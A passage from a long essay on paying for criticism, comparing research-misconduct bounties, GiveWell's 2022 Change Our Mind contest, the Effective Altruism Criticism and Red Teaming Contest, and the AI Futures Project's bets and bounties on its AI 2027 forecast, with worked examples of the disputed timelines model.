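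Said proposes public bounties instead, with larger payments for people who risk more, such as a student who reports a supervisor. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that result from their information. He would start by adding at least $1 million to the federal Office of Research Integrity's current budget of about $15 million, to cover the rewards and at least one employee. Paying only after an official finding would protect the payer from the weak claims that large rewards would otherwise attract, but the critic would have to wait, perhaps for years, without knowing whether they would be paid. Herndon would have received nothing from a bounty tied to fines for fraud, because Reinhart and Rogoff made an honest mistake.

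A payer can also reduce the risk to critics. PubPeer, a website where people discuss published papers, has offered both open comment and anonymity. In a talk listed in Peer Community In's *PCI Webinar Series*, Brandon Stell credits PubPeer's community of analysts with exposing large amounts of questionable research. Anonymity would be harder for ERROR to offer because it has to vouch for its reviewers' expertise, but it could know their names without publishing them.

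Publication is another possible reward. The *Journal of Robustness Reports*, introduced on the Bayesian Spectacles blog, publishes short reanalyses of existing findings. A young researcher can list such an article on a job application, where it may be worth more than 1,000 francs. But publishing also names the critic, so it suits people who need publications more than to avoid making enemies.

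## Two charity criticism contests of 2022: corrected details and foundational objections

Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and calculation to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. GiveWell, one of its best-known organisations, directs donations to the health and anti-poverty programmes that it estimates do the most good per dollar.

In September 2022 GiveWell offered prizes for finding mistakes in its estimates, and limited the contest to criticism it could check. It put forward its own spreadsheets, which were already public, and received 49 qualifying critiques in eight weeks. ERROR had to ask other people to open their work to a reviewer, and most never answered. The same year, three people from the movement ran the Effective Altruism Criticism and Red Teaming Contest, which invited criticism of anything in effective altruism, from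 a single statistic to its moral philosophy. (Red teaming means attacking a plan to find its weak points.) The two contests paid out almost the same amount, $119,500 and $120,000.

### What GiveWell paid for

An entry to GiveWell's Change Our Mind Contest had to identify an empirical, mathematical or logical problem in an existing analysis, and the problem had to change the estimate for some programme by roughly 10% or more. GiveWell would not consider new programmes, changes to presentation alone, or "purely subjective arguments" based only on intuition. At least one researcher who knew the models well would read each entry and judge its clarity, its accuracy, the importance of the issue and its chance of changing where money went. Under the contest's terms, GiveWell decided "in its sole discretion" whether an entry was valid.

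GiveWell offered at least one prize each of $20,000, $10,000 and $5,000, and $500 for up to 50 other entries that met the requirements. The $500 payments worked like a bounty, because any qualifying entry earned one, while the larger prizes were a criticism contest. In December GiveWell awarded two first prizes of $20,000, eight honourable mentions of $5,000 and 39 of the $500 payments. It also gave $20,000 to the Happier Lives Institute, a research group whose earlier critique had inspired the contest.

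One researcher read all 49 entries and listed 100 separate suggestions, so GiveWell paid about $1,000 per suggestion, excluding the Happier Lives grant and staff time. GiveWell already did some of the things suggested, but in a separate spreadsheet or under an unclear label. A few entrants objected to how GiveWell calculated deaths in its model of the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets. GiveWell already knew this calculation was badly built and had a corrected version waiting, but it thought no entrant had found the exact problem. A strict bug bounty would have paid nothing for these reports, though GiveWell learned from them which repair to finish first.

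Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute complained that GiveWell was asking people to "check your working", not to change its mind. His institute wanted GiveWell to measure benefits by asking people about their own wellbeing, and by that measure had found therapy for depression about nine times as cost-effective as cash transfers. The contest rules seemed to exclude this argument. Arjmand (2022) replied to Plant in the comments on *Announcing the Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of our cost-effectiveness analyses* that GiveWell wanted critiques that were "relatively straightforward for us to evaluate", and that a proposal for a wholly new approach was unlikely to affect the large funding decisions due at the end of the year.

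### Checking the water entry

Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present won a first prize for examining GiveWell's model of water chlorination. They calculated that one programme, Dispensers for Safe Water, was 23% less cost-effective than GiveWell had estimated, and that in-line chlorination, which treats water as it flows through a pipe, was only 0.21% less cost-effective (*An Examination of GiveWell’s Water Quality Intervention Cost*). GiveWell went through their suggestions one at a time.

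The easiest criticism to check concerned a formula in GiveWell's "leverage and funging" adjustment, which accounts for how its grants affect what other funders do. GiveWell agreed that the formula looked wrong, said the effect was small, and promised to correct the formula if a further review confirmed the error.

Romer and Romer Present had also found an inconsistency that GiveWell had not noticed. GiveWell's model of a vaccination programme discounted deaths prevented in later years, but the water model did not. GiveWell agreed that the water model should allow for falling deaths from diarrhoea and for general uncertainty about the future. It was less willing to discount future costs, because it regards money as spent on the day it decides to make a grant.

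Other suggestions concerned old or rough inputs. GiveWell had already replaced its published method for estimating savings on medical care, and admitted that its cost figures for in-line chlorination were very rough. The programme prevents deaths caused directly by gut infections and deaths from other causes that those infections make more likely. GiveWell defended its assumption that both kinds of death occur at the same ages, which it thought reasonable.

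The hardest question was how much chlorination reduces deaths from all causes. The available trials suggested a larger effect than GiveWell found believable, so GiveWell limited the effect in its model with a "plausibility cap". Romer and Romer Present added a 2021 trial by Haushofer and colleagues that GiveWell had left out, and this raised the estimate. They also replaced the cap with a Bayesian calculation, which combines the trial evidence with what a researcher expected beforehand.

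In the simplest version of that calculation, m is the effect expected beforehand, τ is the uncertainty about that expectation, x is the trial result and σ is the uncertainty of the trial. The combined estimate is

m + w(x − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher expected chlorination to reduce deaths by 6%, give or take 4 points, and that trials then show a 20% reduction, give or take 8. The weight w is 0.2, and the combined estimate is 8.8%. A 12% cap would instead reduce the trial estimate to 12%. But if the researcher had expected a 10% reduction, the Bayesian estimate would also be 12%. The choice of method therefore matters less here than the prior expectation, which is a judgement.

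GiveWell said it would consider the Bayesian method, but it was comfortable leaving out the extra trial. It thought the trial's result was implausible even at the low end of its margin of error. The result also conflicted with the other strong evidence and would have strongly influenced the combined estimate. Someone who trusted the trial could answer that GiveWell was discarding evidence because it disagreed with the result, and recalculating the estimate would not settle that argument.

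Overall, GiveWell expected its estimate for Dispensers for Safe Water to change by very roughly 5–10%, so the entry that won its top prize barely reached the 10% change GiveWell had asked for. If a programme saves lives for $5,000 each and does nothing else, a 23% fall in cost-effectiveness raises the cost per life saved to about $6,500, and a fall of 5–10% raises it to between $5,260 and $5,560.

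Outside experts could not settle the size of the correction either. *A few comments on cost-effectiveness of water quality interventions*, a set of technical notes updated in March 2023, reports that allowing for a link between the estimates for deaths and for illness would bring the winners' result closer to GiveWell's. The notes give no new figure because their author had no good estimate of how strong the link was.

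### The effect on grants

The Happier Lives critique had a clearer financial effect. GiveWell's model of deworming, which treats children for intestinal worms, assumed that its long-term benefits stay constant. The institute's researchers argued that they decline over time. In a hypothetical case with 40 years of benefits, a decline of 1% a year would reduce the total by 17%, and 2% a year by 31%.

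GiveWell accepted the point and expected to lower its estimate for deworming by 10–30%. It roughly estimated that the change would have affected $2 million to $8 million of past funding. If that money had gone to programmes as good as deworming had seemed to be, the gain would have been worth $200,000 to $2.4 million in donations. The judges of the Red Teaming contest, who awarded the same critique $1,000, warned that its method might exaggerate the decline, so the rate of decline was still uncertain.

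*GiveWell’s Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, argues that even small improvements can pay for such a contest when a charity distributes tens of millions of dollars. An improvement of 0.25% on $50 million of grants is worth $125,000, slightly more than GiveWell paid out.

### Uncertainty and rankings

Noah Haber won the other first prize for an objection to how GiveWell ranks programmes. A funder that picks the programmes with the highest estimates tends to pick ones whose estimates are too high by luck, and this happens most often where the evidence is weakest. This is usually called the optimiser's curse.

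The formula for the water trials also shows how the curse works. Suppose that programmes of the kind GiveWell considers are on average 8 times as good as giving people cash, and typically differ from that average by 2. Programme A has an estimate of 13 with an uncertainty of 4, and programme B has an estimate of 11 with an uncertainty of 1. A has the higher estimate, but using the formula to combine each estimate with the average gives 9 for A and 10.4 for B, so the money should go to B.

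Anyone can follow that demonstration, but it does not show how much GiveWell was losing in practice. Haber wanted GiveWell to assign a range of probabilities to each important input and run many simulations. GiveWell accepted that it had never fully dealt with the problem, but feared that simulations would make its models harder for outsiders to read and obscure why one programme beat another.

A commenter under GiveWell's announcement gave a reason for caution. Suppose a text message reminding a parent about a vaccination is worth $2 and costs either 10 cents or $1. Dividing $2 by the average cost gives a value-to-cost ratio of 3.6, but averaging the two possible ratios, 20 and 2, gives 11. A funder who agrees that uncertainty matters may still not know which ratio to use.

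GiveWell acted on Haber's objection slowly. It later published a plan for handling uncertainty, which the Effective Altruism Forum lists among its posts on the *GiveWell Change Our Mind Contest*. GiveWell researcher Alex Cohen wrote in an online reply that GiveWell's reports showed the effect of varying one input at a time but did not yet give the range of likely results it had promised. GiveWell had run into problems with the full analysis and chose to publish updated reports without it.

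The charity also tried paying for outside views through forecasting. In Metaculus' *Forecast With GiveWell*, people forecast the outcomes of GiveWell's grants and competed for $3,500 in prizes for explaining their reasoning. Events can eventually show whether those forecasts were right, a check that neither 2022 contest could offer.

### A contest about a whole movement

In *Announcing a contest*, Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) promised $100,000 in prizes: $20,000 for winners, $5,000 for runners-up and $1,000 for honourable mentions. They said they might pay another $100,000 for work likely to change the course of effective altruism very significantly. The money came from a fund set up by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which later that year announced much larger prizes for changing its views on AI.

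Judges were to ask how far an entry had changed their minds about something important. The organisers also wanted entries to take a critical stance, address an important issue, and be constructive, open about their reasoning, aware of existing replies, novel and focused. No entry needed all seven qualities, and a piece could win for checking some work and finding it sound. Most of the 13 judges worked for organisations in or close to the movement, and none could veto a winner.

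The contest received 341 submissions, and the organisers disqualified about 45, mostly for being too old. The judges cast nearly 800 votes, or a little over two per submission, and some honourable mentions had only two scores. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, they often disagreed, so luck probably decided many of the contest's smaller prizes.

Two of the three top prizes went to audits of quantitative models. Alex Bates, who posts as Froolow, received $25,000 for a pair of posts. In one he rebuilt GiveWell's whole cost-effectiveness model, noted some minor errors and criticised its structure and its lack of uncertainty analysis. In the other he explained methods for doing that analysis. The judges admired the work but were not sure that GiveWell should change any recommendation because of it. (Bates also won $5,000 from GiveWell.)

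Jennifer Lin received $20,000 for a review of the "biological anchors" report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. That report forecasts when AI could match human abilities by comparing the computing power needed to build it with quantities taken from biology, such as the computation performed over the whole of evolution. Lin was auditing a model, but most of her review, including her main objections, concerned premises that could not be verified. She doubted the assumption that the AI designs of 2022 would reach human-level ability just by being made larger. She also questioned whether evolution gives an upper limit on the computing power needed, because nobody knows how to specify a set of designs that contains a suitable one and can be searched efficiently.

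The third top prize, also $20,000, went to Lukas Gloor for a framework for population ethics, which asks how to weigh actions that affect who will exist. Gloor started from the viewpoint of individual people making decisions, whereas most theories start from an account of what is objectively good. The judges called the work ambitious but abstract. Nobody won the $100,000 prize.

GiveWell could change its own spreadsheets, but the organisers of the Red Teaming contest did not control most of what entrants criticised. When they announced the winners, they listed changes they hoped to see. In *What I learned from the criticism contest*, one judge promised an "EA Bug Tracker" to keep valid criticisms visible.

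### How many winners questioned the foundations?

A winning critique counts as a correctable detail if the people it criticises could accept it by changing particular numbers, calculations, grants or procedures. It counts as a foundational objection if accepting it would mean giving up the aims, method or starting assumptions of their work. The totals below cover every contest prize of $5,000 or more.

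| | GiveWell's contest | Red Teaming contest |
|---|---|---|
| Correctable details | 4 prizes, $35,000 | 3 prizes, $15,000 |
| Borderline | 4 prizes, $35,000 | 3 prizes, $35,000 |
| Foundational objections | 2 prizes, $10,000 | 4 prizes, $50,000 |

The entries on correctable details in GiveWell's work concern water, vaccination payments, iron fortification and insecticide resistance. Both foundational objections are to its "moral weights", the figures it uses to compare, for example, saving a child's life with raising a poor family's income. GiveWell could change a moral weight by editing one spreadsheet cell, but no experiment can show which value is right. Haber's entry on uncertainty is borderline because he criticised the method but accepted the aim of doing the most expected good. The other borderline entries are Bates's review, a second entry on uncertainty, and one that criticised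 both GiveWell's general approach and its model of vitamin A.

In the Red Teaming contest, the winning entries on correctable details criticised two organisations and one funder's grants for criminal justice reform. Lin and Gloor won with foundational objections, as did Tyler Alterman, who described how a life spent maximising good had harmed him, and Michael Nielsen, who criticised the movement as a whole. Bates is again borderline, as are a warning that AI researchers may wrongly believe they are in an arms race and an argument against a niche concept in the study of extinction risk.

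Lin's entry is the hardest to classify, because someone could accept everything she wrote about the forecast and remain a committed effective altruist. If only objections to effective altruism itself count as foundational, three prizes worth $30,000 qualify.

On either count, foundational critics won prize money in the Red Teaming contest. The table can't show whether the judges preferred corrected details, because that also depends on the mix of entries. Four prizes out of ten would suggest a bias against foundational entries if they made up 70% of the total, but a bias in their favour if they made up 20%. To find out, somebody would have to classify the losing entries too.

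### The complaint about the rules

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, attacked the Red Teaming contest's framing before entries closed. In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* (2022), he listed 21 assumptions that he thought effective altruists rarely question, including utilitarianism, a preference for things that can be measured, and a duty to plan one's life around doing good. He disagreed strongly with 13 of them. He complained that the contest invited criticism of the movement's tactics, and to some extent its strategy, but took most of these assumptions for granted.

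Mowshowitz's evidence was a close reading of the organisers' list of seven qualities. They defined an important issue as one that matters for "our ability to do the most good as a movement", which makes little sense to a critic who thinks the movement itself is a mistake. They also preferred constructive entries with specific, realistic proposals. Mowshowitz replied that institutions often suppress bad news by telling people not to report a problem until they have a solution. The preference for openly stated, easily checked reasoning would also put people at a disadvantage if they could not express their worries in numbers. He wanted the judges to drop the list and ask only whether an entry had changed their minds.

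Some of Mowshowitz's reading is strained. The organisers said it was fine just to point out that something was going wrong, and they listed moral questions as a possible subject. He conceded that a literal reading often did not support him, but said the discouraging message came from the tone.

His objection to the constructive criterion is stronger. A critic who shows that a formula is wrong can usually say what to put in its place, but a critic who doubts that anyone can add up different people's happiness has no replacement formula to offer. Mowshowitz's essay won $1,000 in the contest. The judges liked his list of assumptions but marked the essay down on the criterion he had attacked, because it lacked recommendations that many people in the movement would find actionable.

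### Sweeping criticism and criticism that stings

Scott Alexander argued almost the reverse in *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He had drafted most of it before he saw Mowshowitz's essay, so it is only loosely a reply. Alexander thought that those in power find specific criticism more threatening, and so less welcome, than an attack on their whole way of thinking, though people often say the opposite.

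His main example came from psychiatry, his own profession. At a large psychiatric conference, he had counted many sessions on racism and other deep failings of the field. He wrote that psychiatrists will happily agree with such criticism but get annoyed when someone asks why they prescribe esketamine for depression instead of ordinary ketamine. Nobody in particular has to do anything about a failing of the whole field, but the question about ketamine implies that the psychiatrist being asked may be treating patients badly.

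Alexander saw the same pattern in effective altruism. He compared a forum post about the movement's individualism and its faith in objectivity with Nuño Sempere's review of $200 million in criminal justice grants by Open Philanthropy, a large funder. Alexander could guess the forum post's conclusion before reading it, and could think of nobody who would lose status if people agreed with it. Sempere's conclusion was not predictable, reflected badly on identifiable people, and implied that the funder should have stopped the programme sooner. Readers replied politely to Sempere but disputed his arithmetic and his fairness.

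Mowshowitz answered that the psychiatrists were "totally faking it". He thought the conference sessions were a performance, and that anyone who seriously questioned psychiatry as a whole would get strange looks and then be ignored. Alexander published this answer in *Highlights From The Comments On Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism*, along with a comment from a reader who had considered entering the contest but was put off. The reader compared it to an imagined contest in which the Catholic Church offered a prize for essays on its sins, with cardinals as judges and the teachings of Jesus as the standard.

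Alexander partly agreed. He wrote that a new pastor who asks for criticism may want to hear that he sings off-key, and does nothing wrong by rolling his eyes when somebody argues that God does not exist. But the pastor should say beforehand what kind of criticism he wants, and should have thought responsibly about God at some point. This defence suits GiveWell's contest fairly well, because its rules stated the limits. It suits the Red Teaming contest less well, because the organisers had invited people to question the movement's moral premises.

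Alexander's account, unlike Mowshowitz's, explains why a prize for a sweeping objection is weak evidence of an open mind, since the payer can reward the objection without ever acting on it. Sempere's review of the grants won $5,000, a quarter of what Gloor received for moral philosophy, though at least one judge thought that part of the review insinuated more than it showed. But the largest prize of all went to Bates, for specific criticism. GiveWell had welcomed such work, and his review was complimentary overall, so it probably stung less.

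A sweeping objection can also rest on a lot of specific evidence. Another of Alexander's readers, who had studied development economics, said that general complaints about aid often summarise particular failures that specialists know well. An outsider might have to read eleven books to understand them all. Such an objection may be sound, but a judge with 170 entries to read doesn't have time to check.

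### Why judges might prefer details

If criticism contests do favour details, honest judges could cause this by being cautious. Suppose judges score entries out of 10, the average entry deserves 5, and two entries both look like a 9. One is a spreadsheet audit that the judges can check, so they put a weight of 0.8 on their impression and 0.2 on the average, and expect its true quality to be 8.2. The other is a philosophical objection that they can hardly assess, so they put a weight of only 0.2 on their impression and expect 5.8. The audit wins even if the judges are not attached to the assumptions that the philosopher attacks. The organisers of the Red Teaming contest worked against this effect by letting an entry win if a few judges strongly supported it, even when others objected.

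In *Assessment of Errors in Peer Reviews Published With Articles in The BMJ*, a small study of medical peer review, Arthur found a similar pattern. He examined 12 research articles from July 2021, with 21 rounds of review by 45 reviewers. He scored each article's review process from 1 to 5 on how well it dealt with errors in the study itself, such as faulty statistics, and with errors in the underlying model, such as a doubtful diagnostic category or a mistaken belief about how a treatment works. The median scores were 4.5 for study errors and 2 for model errors.

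Arthur, the study's only listed author, called the work preliminary and gave each review process a single score for each kind of error. He had no list of the errors the articles actually contained, so the scores measure how much reviewers discussed an issue, by his standards, not how many errors they missed. Reviewers might neglect the underlying model because it is hard to check, or because they were trained to believe it.

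Shared beliefs could affect a contest too. The Red Teaming panel came largely from within the movement, although one judge, who described their views as left-wing and not consequentialist (roughly, not judging actions only by their results), broadly agreed with Mowshowitz. Shared funding can matter as much as shared philosophy. FTX money was paying for the prizes, and one losing entry argued that the movement's dependence on FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, created conflicts of interest that the movement had not acknowledged. A judge later singled out the entry for praise, while disagreeing with some of its claims. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, within weeks of the results, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The entry had not predicted the fraud, but its warning was specific and important.

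The foundational entries may also have been worse. *What I learned from the criticism contest*, by a judge who had read 170 submissions, reports that most people made the same points, some of which dated from 2011. Another judge suspected that entries that challenged the movement's assumptions more deeply were less likely to make clear recommendations, because doing both takes a lot of work. But repetition does not make an objection wrong. Critics may repeat a foundational objection for a decade because nobody has answered it, whereas a bug bounty can reject duplicates because somebody fixes the bug. The remaining entries may also look weak partly because the rules put off good foundational critics, as they did at least one of Alexander's readers.

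Nielsen suggested adding a second panel of people strongly opposed to effective altruism. It could score the same entries without seeing the first panel's marks. If it also preferred entries that corrected details, shared beliefs would be a poor explanation for the first panel's preference. If it preferred the foundational entries, those entries were probably not weaker in any way that both sides could recognise. Each judge could also record which claims they had been able to check, to show whether doubtful marks went mainly to entries that nobody could verify.

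## The bets and bounties offered on the AI 2027 forecast

GiveWell paid only for criticism it could check, while the Red Teaming contest accepted almost any criticism and relied on its judges. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit, published an AI forecast called AI 2027 and made four offers to people who disagreed with it, each for a different kind of disagreement.

The forecast AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story of how AI might develop. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and Scott Alexander rewrote their draft in a livelier style. In the story, AI systems take over almost all programming at the leading AI company in early 2027. They speed up the research that produces their successors, and about a year later AI is much better than the best humans at every kind of mental work. In one ending,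 the company keeps racing a Chinese rival, and in 2030 AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and makes its AI safe.

One of the project's technical supplements, the timelines forecast, estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI that can do any programming task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. In the podcast interview AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland said that this forecast mainly explained the authors' reasoning. They finished it late, and moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, so they made few changes. A critic could therefore find a serious mistake in the forecast that made little difference to the story.

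### Four offers for four kinds of disagreement

On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project offered $100 for finding an error in its work, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast enough that they would have written the scenario "substantially differently", and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. It also offered to look for a bet with anyone who disagreed about a forecast.

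The $100 offer is a bounty for checkable flaws. The authors decide what counts as an error, but anyone can check their decision against the code and the documents.

The $250 offer depends on the authors' own thinking, which only they can report. It also sets a high bar. When AI 2027 came out, Lifland thought there was an even chance that AI would match top human experts at nearly everything by 2031. A critic could have moved that date by several years without giving him any new reason to rewrite a story set in 2027.

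Events decide who wins a bet. Within weeks the authors had confirmed two bets, one of them on whether a superhuman coder would arrive by the end of 2028. A bet like that can show whether a predicted date was right, but not whether the reasoning behind it was good.

The $2,500 offer pays for work, whether or not the scenario comes true. The authors judge quality, and they named three existing scenarios that would meet their standard, so writers could see what they wanted. The highest payment goes to the submission that is hardest to verify. This makes sense if the authors mainly wanted other people to think through a different future in detail, which takes far longer than reporting a bug.

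### A curve that reaches infinity

The timelines forecast relied on measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems on tasks and records how long the same tasks take people. An AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a person an hour. METR had found that time horizons were doubling at a fairly steady rate.

The simpler of the project's two methods extended this trend. It started in 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and calculated when the horizon would be long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years, while Nikola Jurkovic, who wrote the timelines forecast with him, thought 1.5 months would be enough.

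If every doubling takes 4.5 months, growth is exponential. Growth is superexponential if it is faster than that, and many different curves fit this description. The authors chose one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the doubling before, and Lifland gave it a 45% probability. The time needed for n doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

The total never exceeds 45 months, however large n is. By then the horizon is infinite and has passed every threshold, whatever its starting value. The table shows how long the curve takes to reach a horizon of about 2,000 hours, or one working year, from three starting points.

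| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 13 | 59 months | 34 months |
| 0.9 seconds | 23 | 104 months | 41 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 49 | 221 months | 45 months |

Starting from a horizon a thousand times shorter adds 45 months to the exponential forecast but only 7 to the superexponential one. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before, instead of 10% less, the superexponential forecast from a 15-minute horizon rises from 34 months to 44. In the superexponential model, this modest change to an assumption therefore matters more than a thousandfold error in the measured ability of today's AI. The authors originally treated the 10% as certain, but Lifland later allowed for uncertainty about it.

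Peter Johnson, who posts on Reddit as Mambo-12345, noticed the problem in the spring. When he ran the project's code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. The median moved to 2035 because the simulations without the superexponential curve took much longer. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* post on media and criticism reports his complaint that even "a sloth with an abacus" would lead to human-level AI within a few years.

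The authors admitted there that they had implemented the curve in a "quick-and-dirty way". They replied that nobody should apply it to a sloth, because neither the data nor the theory would support superexponential growth at a sloth's level of ability. This is a fair defence of using the curve only near 2025 levels of ability, but it doesn't justify choosing 10%.

They also said they had relied more on their other method, "benchmarks and gaps". It estimates when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a METR test of machine-learning research, and then adds time for each remaining difference between a tidy test and real work.

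### What the authors conceded

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the timelines forecast that was almost as long as the forecast's write-up. He had meant to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail, but the story kept spreading. Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it came out. He and Kokotajlo replied in an online comment, admitted several mistakes and awarded titotal $500.

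One mistake was a graph that the authors had shared widely to illustrate their forecast. Its caption gave the speed-up as 15% per doubling, but the model used 10%, and the code had not produced the curve. Lifland compared the graph with simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as the story does, and agreed that the graph did not represent them.

The authors also dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth, that AI companies now release models sooner after finishing them. Suppose a company finishes one model in January and releases it in August, then finishes the next the following January and releases it in February. The releases are six months apart, but the company finished the models twelve months apart. Shorter delays make progress look faster than it is, so they should have counted against superexponential growth.

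The last mistake the authors admitted was an inconsistency in the RE-Bench forecasts. Lifland's central estimates, as titotal read them, implied that progress would stop for about two years and then carry on as before. The authors accepted that they should perhaps remove RE-Bench from the model.

The forecasters promised to clarify two other points. Even their "exponential" case grew faster than exponentially, because they assumed that AI would speed up AI research. Their dates for RE-Bench came from personal judgement, although the write-up displayed a curve fitted to data. titotal at first called this a falsehood, but withdrew the word after finding the forecasters' dates in a table he had missed. Both sides could settle such questions by looking at the document or the code.

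The most serious error took longer to confirm. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI research was moving 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had sped up progress by only 3–30%. Titotal blamed an unjustified formula. In their June reply, the authors said they had not looked closely at this part of the critique and probably would not get to it. They had already awarded the $500 by the time they traced the problem largely to a bug in their code, which they explained in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. Fixing the bug alone moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months.

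### What they rejected

titotal's main objection was that the model had too little evidence behind it. METR's data contained only 11 points, and the model had at least nine adjustable numbers. He fitted two different curves to the data, each with three adjustable numbers, and both fitted well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date. He then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, that put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

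The authors liked this demonstration and wrote that it would have fit on their own blog, but they disagreed with titotal about what to do next. He declined to offer a rival model because he thought precise dates would only make people overconfident, and he advised making plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland answered that people can't avoid relying on some view of the future. Someone who decides to go to law school, for example, is betting that AI will leave enough years of legal work to repay the cost. He thought a flawed model combined with intuition was better than intuition alone.

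Lifland and titotal also disagreed about the shape of the curve. Lifland called the choice of function "fairly arbitrary" but found titotal's alternative less plausible. He argued for superexponential growth partly because an AI that is better than humans at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. He also argued that long tasks depend heavily on the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can handle a one-year project may need little more to handle a two-year one. titotal doubted this, because AI learns from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. A reader commenting on *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the copy of the full reply on the forum LessWrong, asked how the forecasters could know that tasks of 12 hours or more don't require abilities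 that current systems lack.

Lifland's argument from definition shows that the curve must bend upwards at some point if AI is ever to surpass people at everything, but not that the bend had begun by 2025 or that each doubling would take 10% less time. In the full reply, the authors conceded that their thinking had been underdeveloped and that an argument in one footnote was flawed. But they also said that 45% had been too low a probability for superexponential growth, which moved them further from their critic on this question.

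Lifland and Kokotajlo made the stronger argument in at least one exchange with titotal about the use of judgement. titotal had fitted a curve to the RE-Bench scores by computer, without assuming a maximum score, and the result implied that AI had almost reached its limit. Lifland and Kokotajlo pointed out that this limit was about 0.5, while known solutions to the tasks score 1.0. Their own limit of 2.0 was still a guess.

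The choice of growth curve shifted the forecast by 20 months, compared with nine for the bug. With its other settings at their median values, the original time-horizon model forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027 under superexponential growth and in September 2028 under exponential growth.

Waiting for data would have been a slow way to settle the matter. If both curves start at 15 minutes and AI does not speed up AI research, the exponential horizon after 18 months is 4 hours and the superexponential one is about 7. The AI 2027 forecast allowed for an initial doubling time anywhere from 2.5 to 9 months, which is more than enough uncertainty to hide that gap. After three years the horizons are 64 hours and nearly 10,000 hours, a difference that would be easy to detect. But tests with such long tasks are very expensive to build, and Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have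 more or less given up measuring horizons by 2027. In that case the best check on the curve would be lost just when it could start to settle the question.

### The "serious possibility" of 2027

The June reply said that the critique did not significantly move the authors' overall median or overturn their core conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were "a serious possibility". Lifland later edited the comment to say that changes prompted by titotal might move the median significantly after all.

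Fixing all the problems titotal and Johnson had pointed out, plus a few small ones the authors found themselves, moved the median in the time-horizon version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

A 30% chance of something so consequential is still a serious possibility, so the authors could fairly say their conclusion still held. But they had never said how low the probability would have to go before they abandoned that conclusion. In the June reply, Lifland put the chance at over 10% even for someone who was confident that growth was not inherently superexponential but accepted the rest of the model. If 10% also counts as serious, a critic could win the argument about the growth curve without refuting the conclusion.

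### Later forecasts

Lifland's personal median for expert-level AI also moved, from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). He attributed this to corrections to the timelines model and to evidence of "downlift", meaning that AI tools could slow programmers down. By November his median was 2035. Kokotajlo's median went from 2028 to about 2030 over the same period.

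At the end of December the project replaced the model. With Lifland's median settings, the new version put a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the old superexponential version did. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes about two of those years to a smaller effect of AI on AI research before the superhuman coder arrives. Updated settings, slower growth in computing power and staff, and a limit on computing power for experiments each added about a year.

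The bug that titotal had exposed explains only part of those two years. The old model had also ignored diminishing returns, which make each further improvement in AI software harder to find. But titotal had also complained that the formula for the research speed-up was unjustified, and revising that part of the model moved the date most. The December post admits the bug without naming him, while the full response to his critique thanks him for his work and says that some of his points were useful in developing the new model.

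The new model kept the superexponential curve as its default. Kokotajlo reported that switching to a purely exponential curve, with his other settings unchanged, delayed the predicted automation of coding by five years, to 2034. Readers continued to object, and one commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog called the superexponential trend their biggest disagreement with the model's default assumptions.

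In its update for the second quarter of 2026, the project reversed direction and moved its forecasts slightly earlier. The authors estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the speed in their story. At 75%, AI would fully automate coding in the middle of 2027, a few months later than in the story.

The same update reduced the role of time horizons, partly because the forecast depended heavily on the superexponential curve, about which people strongly disagreed. It gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's central estimates were that programmers already worked at twice their unaided speed, that the gain over unaided speed (the factor minus 1) doubled every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a factor of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the present factor is only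 1.04, which he considered roughly the lowest plausible value, it takes 44 months. Uplift is hard to measure, but a better measurement of what AI can do today would now change the forecast.

These movements can't show who was right in June 2025, because titotal had given no rival date and much of the later change came from other revisions and new evidence. The arrival of a superhuman coder in 2027 would not prove that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Even if none arrives until 2035, the authors may still have been right to prepare people for an earlier date.

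### What the bounty bought

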